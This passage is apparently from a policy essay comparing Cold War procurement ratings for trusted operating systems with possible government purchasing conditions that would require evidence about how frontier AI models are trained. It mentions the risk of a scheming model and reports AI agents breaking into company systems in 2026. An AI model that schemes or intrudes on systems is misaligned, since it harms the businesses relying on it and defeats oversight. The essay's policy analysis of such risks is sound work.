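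The encryption approach probably won't work for training. A vendor can separate encryption code from the rest of a product, but nobody knows how to isolate a model's honesty in one tested component. The nearest equivalent is a government-only model, which wouldn't change the models everyone else uses.

A developer that stops grading its models' reasoning can sell the same model to every customer, as vendors did with their C2 systems. A ban on looped designs or a large cut in outcome-based training looks more like A1, since it could leave the model well behind its rivals.

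Time would be a bigger problem for AI than it was for operating systems. The National Security Agency's centre took five years to evaluate Blacker, a set of A1 network security devices, and Digital spent nine years on a system it never sold. A frontier model may be the best available for only a few months. If an agency waited six months for an evaluation, it would probably be buying an outdated model, and officials would start asking for exceptions. Evaluators would therefore have to inspect a developer's models during training, which would require much closer cooperation than Digital or IBM ever gave them.

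"C2 by '92" worked because nearly every major operating system got the rating, so agencies had no tempting alternative. Governments could find it easier to create the same situation in AI, because only four or five frontier developers would have to accept a purchasing condition. But one refusal would matter more, particularly if it came from the company with the best model.

Private demand could also develop differently than it did for A1. Banks and retailers had little use for an operating system that tracked military classifications, so the market for A1 never grew beyond the government and its contractors. But a scheming model could harm any company that lets it run software or handle money. If businesses began asking for the same evidence about training as governments, developers would have a reason to provide it beyond the government's 1% of their revenue. Businesses haven't done so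 in large numbers yet, even after AI agents broke into several companies' systems in the summer of 2026.
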